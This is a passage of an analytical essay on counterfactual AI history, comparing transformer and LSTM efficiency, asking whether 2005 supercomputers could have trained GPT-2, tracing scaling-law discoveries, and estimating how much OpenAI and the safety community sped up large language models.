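Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 in nine years. Using a transformer lowered the loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take 7.2 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, that is 20% of the total gain, or nearly two years of progress in algorithms. The 95% range for the 7.2 estimate is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7, and Ho and colleagues later raised the estimate to 9.6 in the conference version of the paper.

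Other people produced these records for other purposes. The transformers were mostly newer and larger than the other models, so the effect of the design is hard to separate from the effects of date and size. Anson Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the lack of good data made the model hard to fit. Ho and colleagues also didn't control for passage length, and longer passages would probably favor the transformer.

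Because the formula gives the transformer the same percentage advantage at every size, the estimated gain can hardly change with compute. It is 6.6 for a training run of 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for one of 10²⁵.

### A gap that grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training both designs themselves. Their transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and their LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every network on the same collection of web text and tuned the step size separately for each design. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted the part of the loss that they thought no model could remove and fitted a curve to the rest:

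avoidable loss = A × C⁻ᵃ

C is the compute used in training. The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, the transformer's avoidable loss falls by 19% and the LSTM's by only 14%. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gap in compute grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. For models with an avoidable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For better models, with an avoidable loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, and at 352 when they extend the curves to those of 2023.

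They describe 77 as slightly above earlier estimates and say that Ho and colleagues found a factor of 60. But Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7.2, or 9.6 in the later version. The 60 almost certainly comes from an example that Ho and colleagues quoted from Hernandez and Brown (2020). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that a transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, but that figure includes three years of other improvements. Hernandez and Brown found a factor of 9 when they compared the transformer with a translation model that Google had published only a year before it. The two main studies therefore disagree by a factor of about ten at the scale of 2017, and by more at larger scales.

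Gundlach and colleagues' experiment is the better test because they changed the design while holding the text and tuning method fixed. They also checked whether the transformer's lead came from eight years of refinement. Removing four improvements made since 2017 reduced its efficiency by a factor of only 1.33 and barely changed the exponent, from 0.093 to 0.089. So the original design already had most of the advantage.

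The 352 is much less certain than the 7.9 because it comes from extending the curves to training runs tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 from all improvements up to 2023. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, keeping the small-scale results fixed, that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

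The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. They had a single layer, and training traced errors back through only 32 tokens, following a recipe from 2017. Adding a second layer made the results worse. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they note that the field took years to find the best way to scale transformers. Other studies disagree on whether designs differ in their exponents. One on speech recognition agreed with Gundlach and colleagues that transformers improve faster than LSTMs as they grow, but two others found little difference between designs.

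A compute-equivalent gain understates the gap between LSTMs and transformers because it counts only arithmetic and ignores the time a chip spends waiting for an LSTM's previous step. For long texts, that waiting would add to the chip time the LSTM needs.

The growing gap also helps explain why nobody pursued Schmidhuber's idea in 1992. If the two curves hold at very small scales, they cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, which would have taken a desktop computer of that year weeks or months. Anyone who compared an early transformer with a recurrent network on such a machine would have seen no advantage for the transformer. Gwern described the same problem for neural networks in general.

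### From compute to years

The compute that developers used for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, a design that is worse by some factor reaches the same performance later by

years = ln(factor) / ln(4.1)

| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Factor | Years of growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | 9.6 | 1.6 |
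| Gundlach and colleagues, smaller models | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, larger models | 29 | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute | 77 | 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2023 | 352 | 4.2 |

The last figure is for the transformer as developers used it before 2022, when they tended to make networks too large for the amount of training text. Correcting that balance multiplies the gap by 3.7, to about 1,300, and raises the time to about five years.

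The last column gives the counterfactual delay only if spending would have grown just as fast with a worse design. Most of the growth in training compute came from rising budgets, while computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. At that rate alone, making up a factor of 77 would take 13 years, and a factor of 352 would take 17. At 352 times its actual price, GPT-3 would have cost nearly $1.8 billion, which no company would have spent on an experiment in 2020.

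Companies raised their budgets because larger models kept getting better. LSTMs also improve with more compute, but by about a quarter less for each tenfold increase, so the case for raising budgets again would have been weaker each time. This could have made the delay much longer than four years.

The other assumption behind the table is that nobody would have improved on the LSTM. This makes the delay look too long, since researchers were already replacing the LSTM in several ways.

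### What could have taken its place

The LSTM is slow because it passes its state through curved functions at every step, so a computer can't work out step 1,000 without doing the 999 before it. A simpler rule avoids this:

stateₜ = a × stateₜ₋₁ + b × tokenₜ

Two steps of this rule combine into one of the same kind:

state₂ = a² × state₀ + a × b × token₁ + b × token₂

A computer can therefore combine neighboring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and cover 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. State-space models use this kind of rule, which comes from control engineering. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023. Its rule changes with each token, so the network can keep or discard information depending on the input. With up to about three billion weights, Mamba predicted text at least as well as transformers of the same size. Its computation grows in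 proportion to the length of the text, while a standard transformer's grows with the square of the length.

Others rebuilt recurrent networks directly. RWKV, started by the programmer Bo Peng, reached 14 billion weights in 2023. Sepp Hochreiter, who had invented the LSTM with Schmidhuber, published a modernized version called xLSTM with colleagues in 2024. Part of it can process a whole text in parallel.

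These designs show that good language models don't need attention in every layer. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened without the transformer, because their inventors had the transformer to work from. RWKV grew out of an attempt by Apple researchers to simplify the transformer, and Hochreiter's group borrowed techniques from modern language models. The state-space line had independent roots, but one of its early successes was on a set of tests that Google researchers had designed to compare more efficient transformers. One of Mamba's immediate forerunners came from studying which simple memory tasks attention could do and state-space models couldn't.

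Computer vision is a similar case. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, point out that older convolutional networks became competitive with transformers on large image collections once researchers gave them some of the same design improvements. Like Hooker, they conclude that the field's path is partly arbitrary, and they argue that researchers can't judge a neglected design fairly without putting comparable effort into it. That is a good reason to doubt comparisons with neglected designs, including Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs. But the vision case also implies that the convolutional networks caught up because researchers copied transformers, which they could not have done if transformers had not existed.

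The mixed designs of 2025 and 2026 suggest that attention does something the alternatives do less well. IBM's Granite 4 models of 2025 use about nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from the same year, uses three recurrent layers, which need less computation, for each full attention layer, and Qwen3.5 kept a similar mixture in 2026. These models all retain some full attention, probably because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text. MiniMax used a form of attention that needs less computation in most layers of a model it released in January 2025, then went back to full attention for its next generation because the lighter form did worse on long chains of reasoning. Without attention, language models might therefore still have been useful but noticeably worse at working with long documents.

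The best evidence about substitutes for the transformer comes from the year before it was published, when other designs could not have copied it. In late 2016 DeepMind published a convolutional translator that processed text in parallel, and researchers at Salesforce published a simplified recurrent network that ran up to 16 times as fast as an LSTM. Facebook's translator followed in May 2017. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, reports that the single-network version of Facebook's system was almost as accurate as the best earlier single network and took a similar amount of compute to train. That was about five times as much compute as the transformer needed, a gap equal to a little over one year of growth in compute.

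Nobody has measured how such a convolutional network would compare with a transformer at the scale of GPT-3, and its disadvantage might have grown, as the LSTM's did. Still, Google, Facebook and Salesforce were all working on faster networks for text, and Facebook's already included attention. Without the transformer, an efficient, parallel design would more plausibly have arrived one to three years later than four or five. The longer estimate comes from comparing the transformer with an LSTM, and it would hold only if all three companies had stopped that work.

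## How long did large language models wait after the hardware existed?

Someone would probably have found a design about as good as the transformer by 2020 even without Google's team. Computers may have been fast enough to train a large language model long before that. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight calculates that a supercomputer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. If so, something other than hardware delayed language models by more than a decade.

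### A supercomputer from 2005 and a model from 2019

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute it took to train GPT-2. Dynomight compares four rough estimates and settles on 10²¹ FLOP. The lowest estimate, 1.9 × 10²⁰, is for a single pass through the training text. The highest, 2.5 × 10²¹, is as much as a model of the same size needed to learn from 14 times as much text.

IBM's BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008. It cost $290 million, and by November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training GPT-2 on it would have taken

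10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

The estimates range from 8 to 103 days, so BlueGene/L could have done the arithmetic within a few months. If the machine had a useful life of five years, 41 days of its time was worth about $6.5 million.

Dynomight dates GPT-2 to 2018, but that was the year of its smaller predecessor, GPT. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on February 14. OpenAI held back the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, until that November (ADTmag, *OpenAI Language Model Update*, 2019). The gap is therefore a little over 13 years.

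### Why the run would have taken years

The 41-day estimate assumes that BlueGene/L would have run at full speed throughout. GPT-2's weights fill about 6 gigabytes, but each of the machine's 65,536 nodes had only about half a gigabyte of memory. Programmers would have had to split the network across many nodes and lose speed to coordination, as happened with Google's cat-recognizing network, though BlueGene/L had much faster links. Very large runs are still difficult. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, describes companies training on chips and network parts so new that rare, strange errors kept appearing. BlueGene/L was also new in 2005, so a third or a tenth of its full speed seems more realistic.

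Dynomight's figure also assumes a transformer, which nobody had in 2005. If training an LSTM instead takes 60 times as long, the 41 days become about 6.7 years, longer than BlueGene/L's time as the world's fastest computer.

| Network design | Compute relative to a transformer | At full speed | At a third of full speed | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | 41 days | 4 months | 13 months |
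| Convolutional network with attention | 5 | 7 months | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |
| LSTM, low estimate | 7.2 | 10 months | 2.4 years | 8 years |
| LSTM, common estimate | 60 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 67 years |

The low estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. Extending the curves of Gundlach and colleagues would put the penalty at GPT-2's scale even higher than 60. The smaller techniques missing in 2005 matter less, since most of those that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

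The LSTM might also have been unable to stay coherent for a page or more, the ability that made GPT-2 impressive. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

So the hardware of 2005 was sufficient only for someone who already knew about the transformer. Assuming the 60-fold penalty and a third of full speed, the first machine that could have trained a comparable LSTM in about four months was Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in late 2012. By that measure, the wait was about six years.

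### Was there enough text?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. A reader of Dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected that much text in 2005. Kaplan and colleagues used a larger version of the same collection, which had 16.2 billion words in 96 gigabytes. At that ratio, GPT-2's text would be about 6.7 billion words.

By 2006, Google had about 150 times as much text as GPT-2 needed. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced that the company had processed just over a trillion words from public web pages. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007), published 12 years before GPT-2, reported training on up to 2 trillion tokens.

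Those were n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of how often each word has followed the previous few. They work well for choosing the more natural of two translations. But most long sequences of words never appear twice, even in a trillion words, so an n-gram model can't follow an argument or a story for a page.

The quality of the text would have been harder to match than the quantity. OpenAI took only pages that users had linked to and voted for on Reddit, a discussion site that opened in June 2005. Google could have used its own ranking of pages, which relied on links from other sites, so text was no obstacle for it. It also had large data centers and a team working on language models. Researchers elsewhere would have had to gather the pages themselves, since Google released only its word counts.

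### What nobody knew in 2005

Dynomight's explanation is that nobody knew what the money would buy. In 1961 American engineers understood the physics of reaching the moon and could plan a route to it. Researchers working on language models in 2000 didn't know how to improve them, what that would cost, or how good the result would be. They could justify only small steps, and they needed results from each one to justify the next.

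Dynomight imagines that civilization collapses and that, a thousand years later, people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text are enough to train a useful one. Dynomight thinks they would build one sooner after reaching that point than we did.

That is plausible, but the remembered sentence is true only for something like a transformer. People who used 10²¹ FLOP to train an LSTM would have got a much weaker model and might have concluded that the old story was a myth, though the sentence would still have given them a reason to keep looking for a better network. Gwern thinks cheaper computing was the way out of the trap he describes. Dynomight's story suggests that reliable information could have been a way out earlier, but we can't tell from the thought experiment how many years earlier.

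### From thirteen years to two

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give a much shorter gap for GPT-4, a later model. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at that level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They treat this as evidence that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, but they give the estimate in one sentence and don't show how they calculated it. All three also run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate whole jobs, so they have an interest in presenting automation as inevitable.

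The table uses Dynomight's method as a rough check. For each model, it shows a leading supercomputer that could have done the training arithmetic in about four months or less, assuming the machine ran at full speed and the model was a transformer. GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate.

| Model | Training compute | Supercomputer | Time needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 10²¹ FLOP | BlueGene/L, 2005 | 41 days | 13 years |
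| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Tianhe-2, China, 2013 | 102 days | 7 years |
| GPT-4 (trained in 2022) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Fugaku, Japan, 2020 | 116 days | 2 years |

Fugaku's time is based on its speed with the lower-precision numbers that suit neural networks, so the comparison is loose, but it gives the same date as Barnett and colleagues' estimate. However, GPT-4 is a favorable example for their argument, because by 2020 OpenAI was already looking for the largest computer it could get and chipmakers were designing for customers like it. GPT-2's gap of six to 13 years fits their claim badly, and they don't discuss it.

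### Who discovered the scaling laws

Part of the reason the gap shrank is that researchers learned to use scaling laws to predict what a larger model would achieve.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese company Baidu, trained networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. They started with a small slice of the training data, roughly doubled it again and again, and looked for the best network at each size. This took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In every field the error followed a power law:

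error = a × D⁻ᵇ

For language models that predicted words, the loss fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.066, where D is the amount of training data. Ten times as much text reduced the loss by about 14%, and halving it would have taken roughly 36,000 times as much text. These returns were poor, but they were steady and predictable. Hestness and colleagues wrote that such curves could help people decide whether to collect more data or buy more computing. Their word models were LSTMs and a related recurrent design, so researchers didn't need the transformer to see the pattern.

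Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and network size in one formula:

error = a / nᵅ + b / mᵝ + c

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number of weights, and c is the error that remains however large n and m become. Their full version adds a correction for very small networks and datasets. They predicted the results of large networks from networks with a sixteenth of the weights, trained on an eighth of the data. Their predictions for an image collection and a set of Wikipedia articles were off by less than 5% on average.

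In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a study of transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. They found that loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced loss by 11%. By this rule, the 300-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would reduce it by about 25%. They also advised spending most of any extra compute on larger networks, but later work showed that this favored network size too heavily.

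These findings were only partly independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues called the Baidu study the most relevant earlier work, and Kaplan and colleagues listed it among the closest to theirs. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI study, had also worked at Baidu on Deep Speech 2, a speech system whose errors fell along a similar curve as its training data grew. The work by Rosenfeld's and Kaplan's groups does look like a near-simultaneous discovery, since Kaplan and colleagues noted that similar predictions by Rosenfeld's group appeared after their own work was finished.

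By the delay formula, removing OpenAI's study would have caused no delay, because Rosenfeld and colleagues published four months earlier. Removing Baidu's might have caused a delay of a year or two. But in 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft had already tested programs that choose between easily confused words on up to a billion words of text. Hestness and colleagues thought those results also followed a power law, so the pattern could have been found well before BlueGene/L.

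### What a reliable forecast was worth

Scaling laws let researchers test an idea on small models before training a full-sized one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

Suppose a full run costs $100 million and a team needs 100 trials to get the method right. At full size, the trials would cost $10 billion. At a thousandth of the size, they would cost $10 million, and a single full run would bring the total to $110 million, about a ninetieth as much. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, a fall in price that large would take about 13 years.

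Small trials were possible in 2005. A run with a ten-thousandth of GPT-2's compute would have taken most of a year on a good desktop computer, or six minutes on BlueGene/L. But few people would have trusted a forecast for a run ten thousand times larger than any they had tried. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no theory explaining their curves and didn't know whether a lower loss would bring useful new abilities, so a sponsor could learn little from a forecast of the loss about what the model would be able to do.

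### What the shrinking gap means for the three views

The falling price of computing explains part of the wait for GPT-2. If computing per dollar grew 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, the $6.5 million run of 2005 would have cost between $80,000 and $215,000 by 2019, an amount a research company could easily risk. Price explains the wait for GPT-3 less well. OpenAI spent about $5 million on GPT-3 in 2020, close to what the supercomputer run would have cost 15 years earlier, but by 2020 someone expected that spending to produce results.

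That supports the contingent view for the earlier period. Nobody can train a model before the hardware exists, so the gap is also the most time anyone could have saved. This was between six and 13 years for GPT-2, depending on whether the person also had to invent a better network, and about two years for GPT-4. A bold sponsor or a persuasive researcher could therefore have changed the date of the first impressive language model by much more than the dates of its successors.

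The gap also closed quickly once companies started trying, as people who think only the timing was contingent would expect. Compute grew about 20,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or roughly 17-fold a year, compared with about 4-fold a year for notable models in general. Language models may therefore be an example of a technology catching up with its hardware, which Heninger couldn't find elsewhere. The comparison makes the catch-up look somewhat stronger than it was, because GPT-2 was small for its time and other kinds of AI were already using more compute. The catch-up also depended on money. In 2020, the blog post *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that technology companies could already afford models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. Two years later, GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3.

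Dynomight also concludes that "the most dangerous thing is the demo." A company can keep its methods secret, but once it shows what a model can do, its rivals know that the money to build one won't be wasted. GPT-2 is a fair test of this claim. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training text and the training code, though it acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce its results. By August 2019 Nvidia had trained a similar network with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as GPT-2, and in October Google followed with one of 11 billion. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, when withholding it no longer protected much.

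But a demonstration has this effect only on people who believe it. Even the GPT-3 paper met mostly with scoffing at first. Baidu's curves, public since 2017, seem to have persuaded far fewer people to build large language models than GPT-2's fluent made-up news story about talking unicorns did.

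## How much sooner did language models arrive because of OpenAI?

If GPT-2's unicorn story persuaded people whom Baidu's scaling curves had not, OpenAI may have made later language models arrive sooner. Estimates of how much sooner range from six months to more than seven years. They differ partly because people read the evidence differently and partly because they compare what happened with different alternative histories. Some imagine history without a single paper, some without OpenAI, and some without the whole community of people worried about AI who helped create OpenAI.

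### The decisions

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. That December he and Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others. Musk gave it $38 million in its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial.

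OpenAI's best-known early work was on video games, and language was a small project run by the researcher Alec Radford. In 2017 he trained an LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favorable, although the training data did not label reviews as positive or negative. After the transformer appeared, Radford switched to it. GPT-1 came out in June 2018. It had 117 million weights and was trained for a month on eight graphics chips.

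OpenAI might have dropped its language models or given them too few chips if Musk had taken control of the company, as he nearly did. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its researchers that children on the internet could do better. Brockman was a defendant and had reason to make Musk look bad. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a 2017 plan for a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority and chosen four of 12 board members, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever chose one each. The founders couldn't agree, and Musk left in 2018.

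GPT-2, again largely Radford's project, was 13 times the size of GPT-1. Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Sutskever had long wanted to build something like it. According to quotations from Karen Hao's 2025 history of OpenAI, collected in Screvi's *Empire of AI*, he believed that data and algorithms mattered but compute mattered most, and that a model on the scale of the human brain would lead to AGI.

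GPT-3 was the first of these models that was expensive to train. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. The commonly quoted $5 million is at the bottom of that range. Failed runs and smaller experiments brought the total to about $49 million. The core team had 25 people.

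The next step was training on human preferences, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published together in 2017. People first write good answers for the model to copy. Then they compare pairs of its answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people prefer A 88% of the time. Finally, training adjusts the language model's weights to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

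OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the company wanted to test its systems for serving users before releasing GPT-4, which had finished training that August. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to try the chatbot, and Brockman didn't expect the public to love a model that his staff already found poor. OpenAI therefore did not foresee that ChatGPT would do the most to win over the public.

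### What rivals were building

Several companies were training large language models before GPT-3, and more did so afterwards.

| Model | Developer | Public from | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
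| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |

GPT-3 was ten times the size of its nearest rival, but the gap in training compute was much smaller. Google used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train Meena, a chatbot, and OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ to train GPT-3. If Google had increased its training compute at the usual pace of 4.1 times a year, it would have reached GPT-3's level about nine months after Meena, in the autumn of 2020. In June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper, Google also published a translation system with 600 billion weights, though the system used only a small part of them for any one word. Google must have started that work before the GPT-3 paper came out.

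None of those projects tested whether one large model could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the idea that made GPT-3 important. Google had the chips but used them for translation and conversation.

Microsoft was further behind. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Bill Gates and chief executive Satya Nadella, chief technology officer Kevin Scott (2019) wrote that he had at first wrongly dismissed the AI laboratories' contests over game-playing programs. Microsoft had needed about six months to copy BERT, a Google language model with 340 million weights, even though it had the design. Scott judged the company "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale." Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted to go ahead. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and at least $10 billion more later.

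The executive who wrote the email was arguing for a large investment, so he had a reason to stress how far behind Microsoft was. Eight months later, Microsoft published Turing-NLG, which was 50 times the size of the BERT model the company had struggled to copy. A rich company could catch up quickly once its leaders cared, but Microsoft's leaders cared partly because of OpenAI's progress.

### Cottier's estimate of six months

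Cottier studied how the developers of nine models, including GPT-3, came to build them. Companies outside the leading group were short of compute and experienced engineers. DeepMind and Google had both, as well as the data, but in his view they did not appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size.

He first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 came than people in the field would have expected, by averaging three figures.

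| Method | GPT-3 early by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Extending the trend but allowing for unusually large models | 2 months | 50% |
| The opinion of one researcher who had trained such models | 12 months | 20% |

The estimate is a weighted average, 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months, with a 90% range of 5 to 17. The method is fragile. The 25 months is an average of five extrapolations that range from 9 to 75 months, and dropping the 75 lowers the final estimate to about nine. The 2-month figure, which gets half the weight, is one Cottier read off a graph by eye.

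To estimate how much GPT-3 had sped up work at DeepMind and Google, Cottier reduced the 11 months to six and widened the range to 1 to 18 months. His main reasons were that interest in large language models had been growing since 2018, and that Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him GPT-3 had impressed her but not surprised her. Turc thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale. She couldn't guess when, because Google had the resources but might not have made it a priority.

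The order of events gives some support to the view that language models would have arrived only slightly later without OpenAI. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead the project, told Cottier that the scaling work had started before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-3 added "an organizational push". But Irving had come to DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, so OpenAI's fastest rival was not fully independent of it. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, 14 months before Gopher, which would make OpenAI's lead longer than the publication dates imply.

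Apart from DeepMind, no developer acted as if it had already been about to build such a model. Naver was the first company to announce one that met Cottier's definition, a year after GPT-3, and Google took about 18 months to produce a model better than GPT-3. Meta later trained a close copy of GPT-3 in 78 days, so a team that was ready in May 2020 could have announced its own within months. The longer delays suggest that most of the projects began only after their developers had seen GPT-3, and that six months is a somewhat low estimate for everyone but DeepMind.

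GPT-3's influence came partly from its release as a product. Searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks after the paper was published, then jumped in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of the model writing working software.

### The guess of three to seven years

A LessWrong commenter guessed, with little confidence, that someone would have built a system like ChatGPT 3 to 7 years later if OpenAI had neither scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 nor invested in training on human preferences. The commenter thought few organizations were in a position to try either, and fewer would have done so soon.

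| What is missing | What comes later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 and scaling-law papers | Similar models at DeepMind and Google | 6 months (Cottier) |
| OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and human preferences | A system like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years (LessWrong commenter) |
| The safety community's part in founding the leading companies | AGI | Under 4 years to about 5 years, with some guesses much higher (other commenters) |

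Cottier's figure is the time rivals needed to cover the last step, in a history that still includes GPT-1, GPT-2, and the people who took OpenAI's experience to other companies. It therefore can't be used as an estimate of OpenAI's whole influence. The two estimates could both be right if the earlier models, the work on human preferences and the decision to release a chatbot together brought language models forward by at least another two and a half years.

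That seems too long, because each of those steps had a substitute. Researchers had pretrained recurrent networks on ordinary text before GPT-1, and Google released BERT four months after it, although BERT's designers knew of GPT-1 and matched its size for comparison. DeepMind had helped invent training on human preferences, and in September 2022 it described its own chatbot trained that way. Google needed OpenAI the least. Its engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, worked on LaMDA, the successor to its chatbot Meena. Google demonstrated LaMDA in 2021 but wouldn't let the public use it. De Freitas and Shazeer left that year to start Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to everyone in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT.

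Falling costs are also evidence against an estimate of seven years. Cottier estimates that the final training run of Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's had cost two years earlier. Most of the saving came from better chips. In 2022, DeepMind found a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, which cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by another factor of three. An effort that OpenAI could barely afford in 2019 would have been affordable for many startups a few years later.

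In a 2020 exchange about GPT-3, one side argued that companies were already building bigger models because they worked better, and that without OpenAI they would have reached something like GPT-3 through incremental research, at most a handful of years later. Gwern replied that plenty of companies could have built something like AlexNet years before a student did, but hadn't. He added that 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced an ordinary model even as large as Turing-NLG. He was right that companies were hesitant, but the record also supports a delay of roughly a handful of years.

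Without OpenAI, a model of GPT-3's ability would probably have appeared in 2021 or 2022, most likely at Google. Google's reluctance to release LaMDA suggests the public would have waited longer for a good chatbot, perhaps until a startup offered one. Something like ChatGPT would most likely have arrived one to three years later than it did. The delay could have been shorter, because Sutskever, Amodei and Irving had all worked at Google before joining OpenAI and might have pushed for the same experiments there.

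### What worry about risk changed

The 2017 negotiations make it hard to believe Brockman's claim to Stratechery that he saw no other way OpenAI could have got to where it is. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman said that OpenAI was started partly to keep AGI out of any one person's control, and that Musk's demands had made him extremely uncomfortable. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, recalled Musk telling staff as he left in 2018 that he would build AGI elsewhere, quickly, because he feared others would misuse it. Achiam called the plan reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. The people giving these accounts had money at stake, more than $50 million in Achiam's case. The jury didn't settle whose version was true because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, KTVU reported.

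Concern about risk did affect how OpenAI released its work. The company published GPT-2 in stages. It held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, by Cottier's estimate, and wrote it to attract as little attention as possible. One senior employee recalled the delay as tense because a rival might publish first. DeepMind waited a year to describe Gopher, partly to limit the spread of something that could do harm. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, held back an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022. These delays lasted months and did not stop the models from spreading.

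Worry about risk also helped create the products. The people who developed training on human preferences wanted AI to do what humans meant, and their method turned an erratic text predictor into an assistant that millions of people wanted to use. Irving said the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models partly to test ideas for making AI safe. Without that worry, chatbots might have been blunter, as in the Quiet Timeline, and fewer people at DeepMind might have asked for larger models.

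### Did the safety community speed AI up?

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, but he was describing his own motives for starting OpenAI. Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Brockman ran a weekly reading group on AI safety at his previous company, Stripe.

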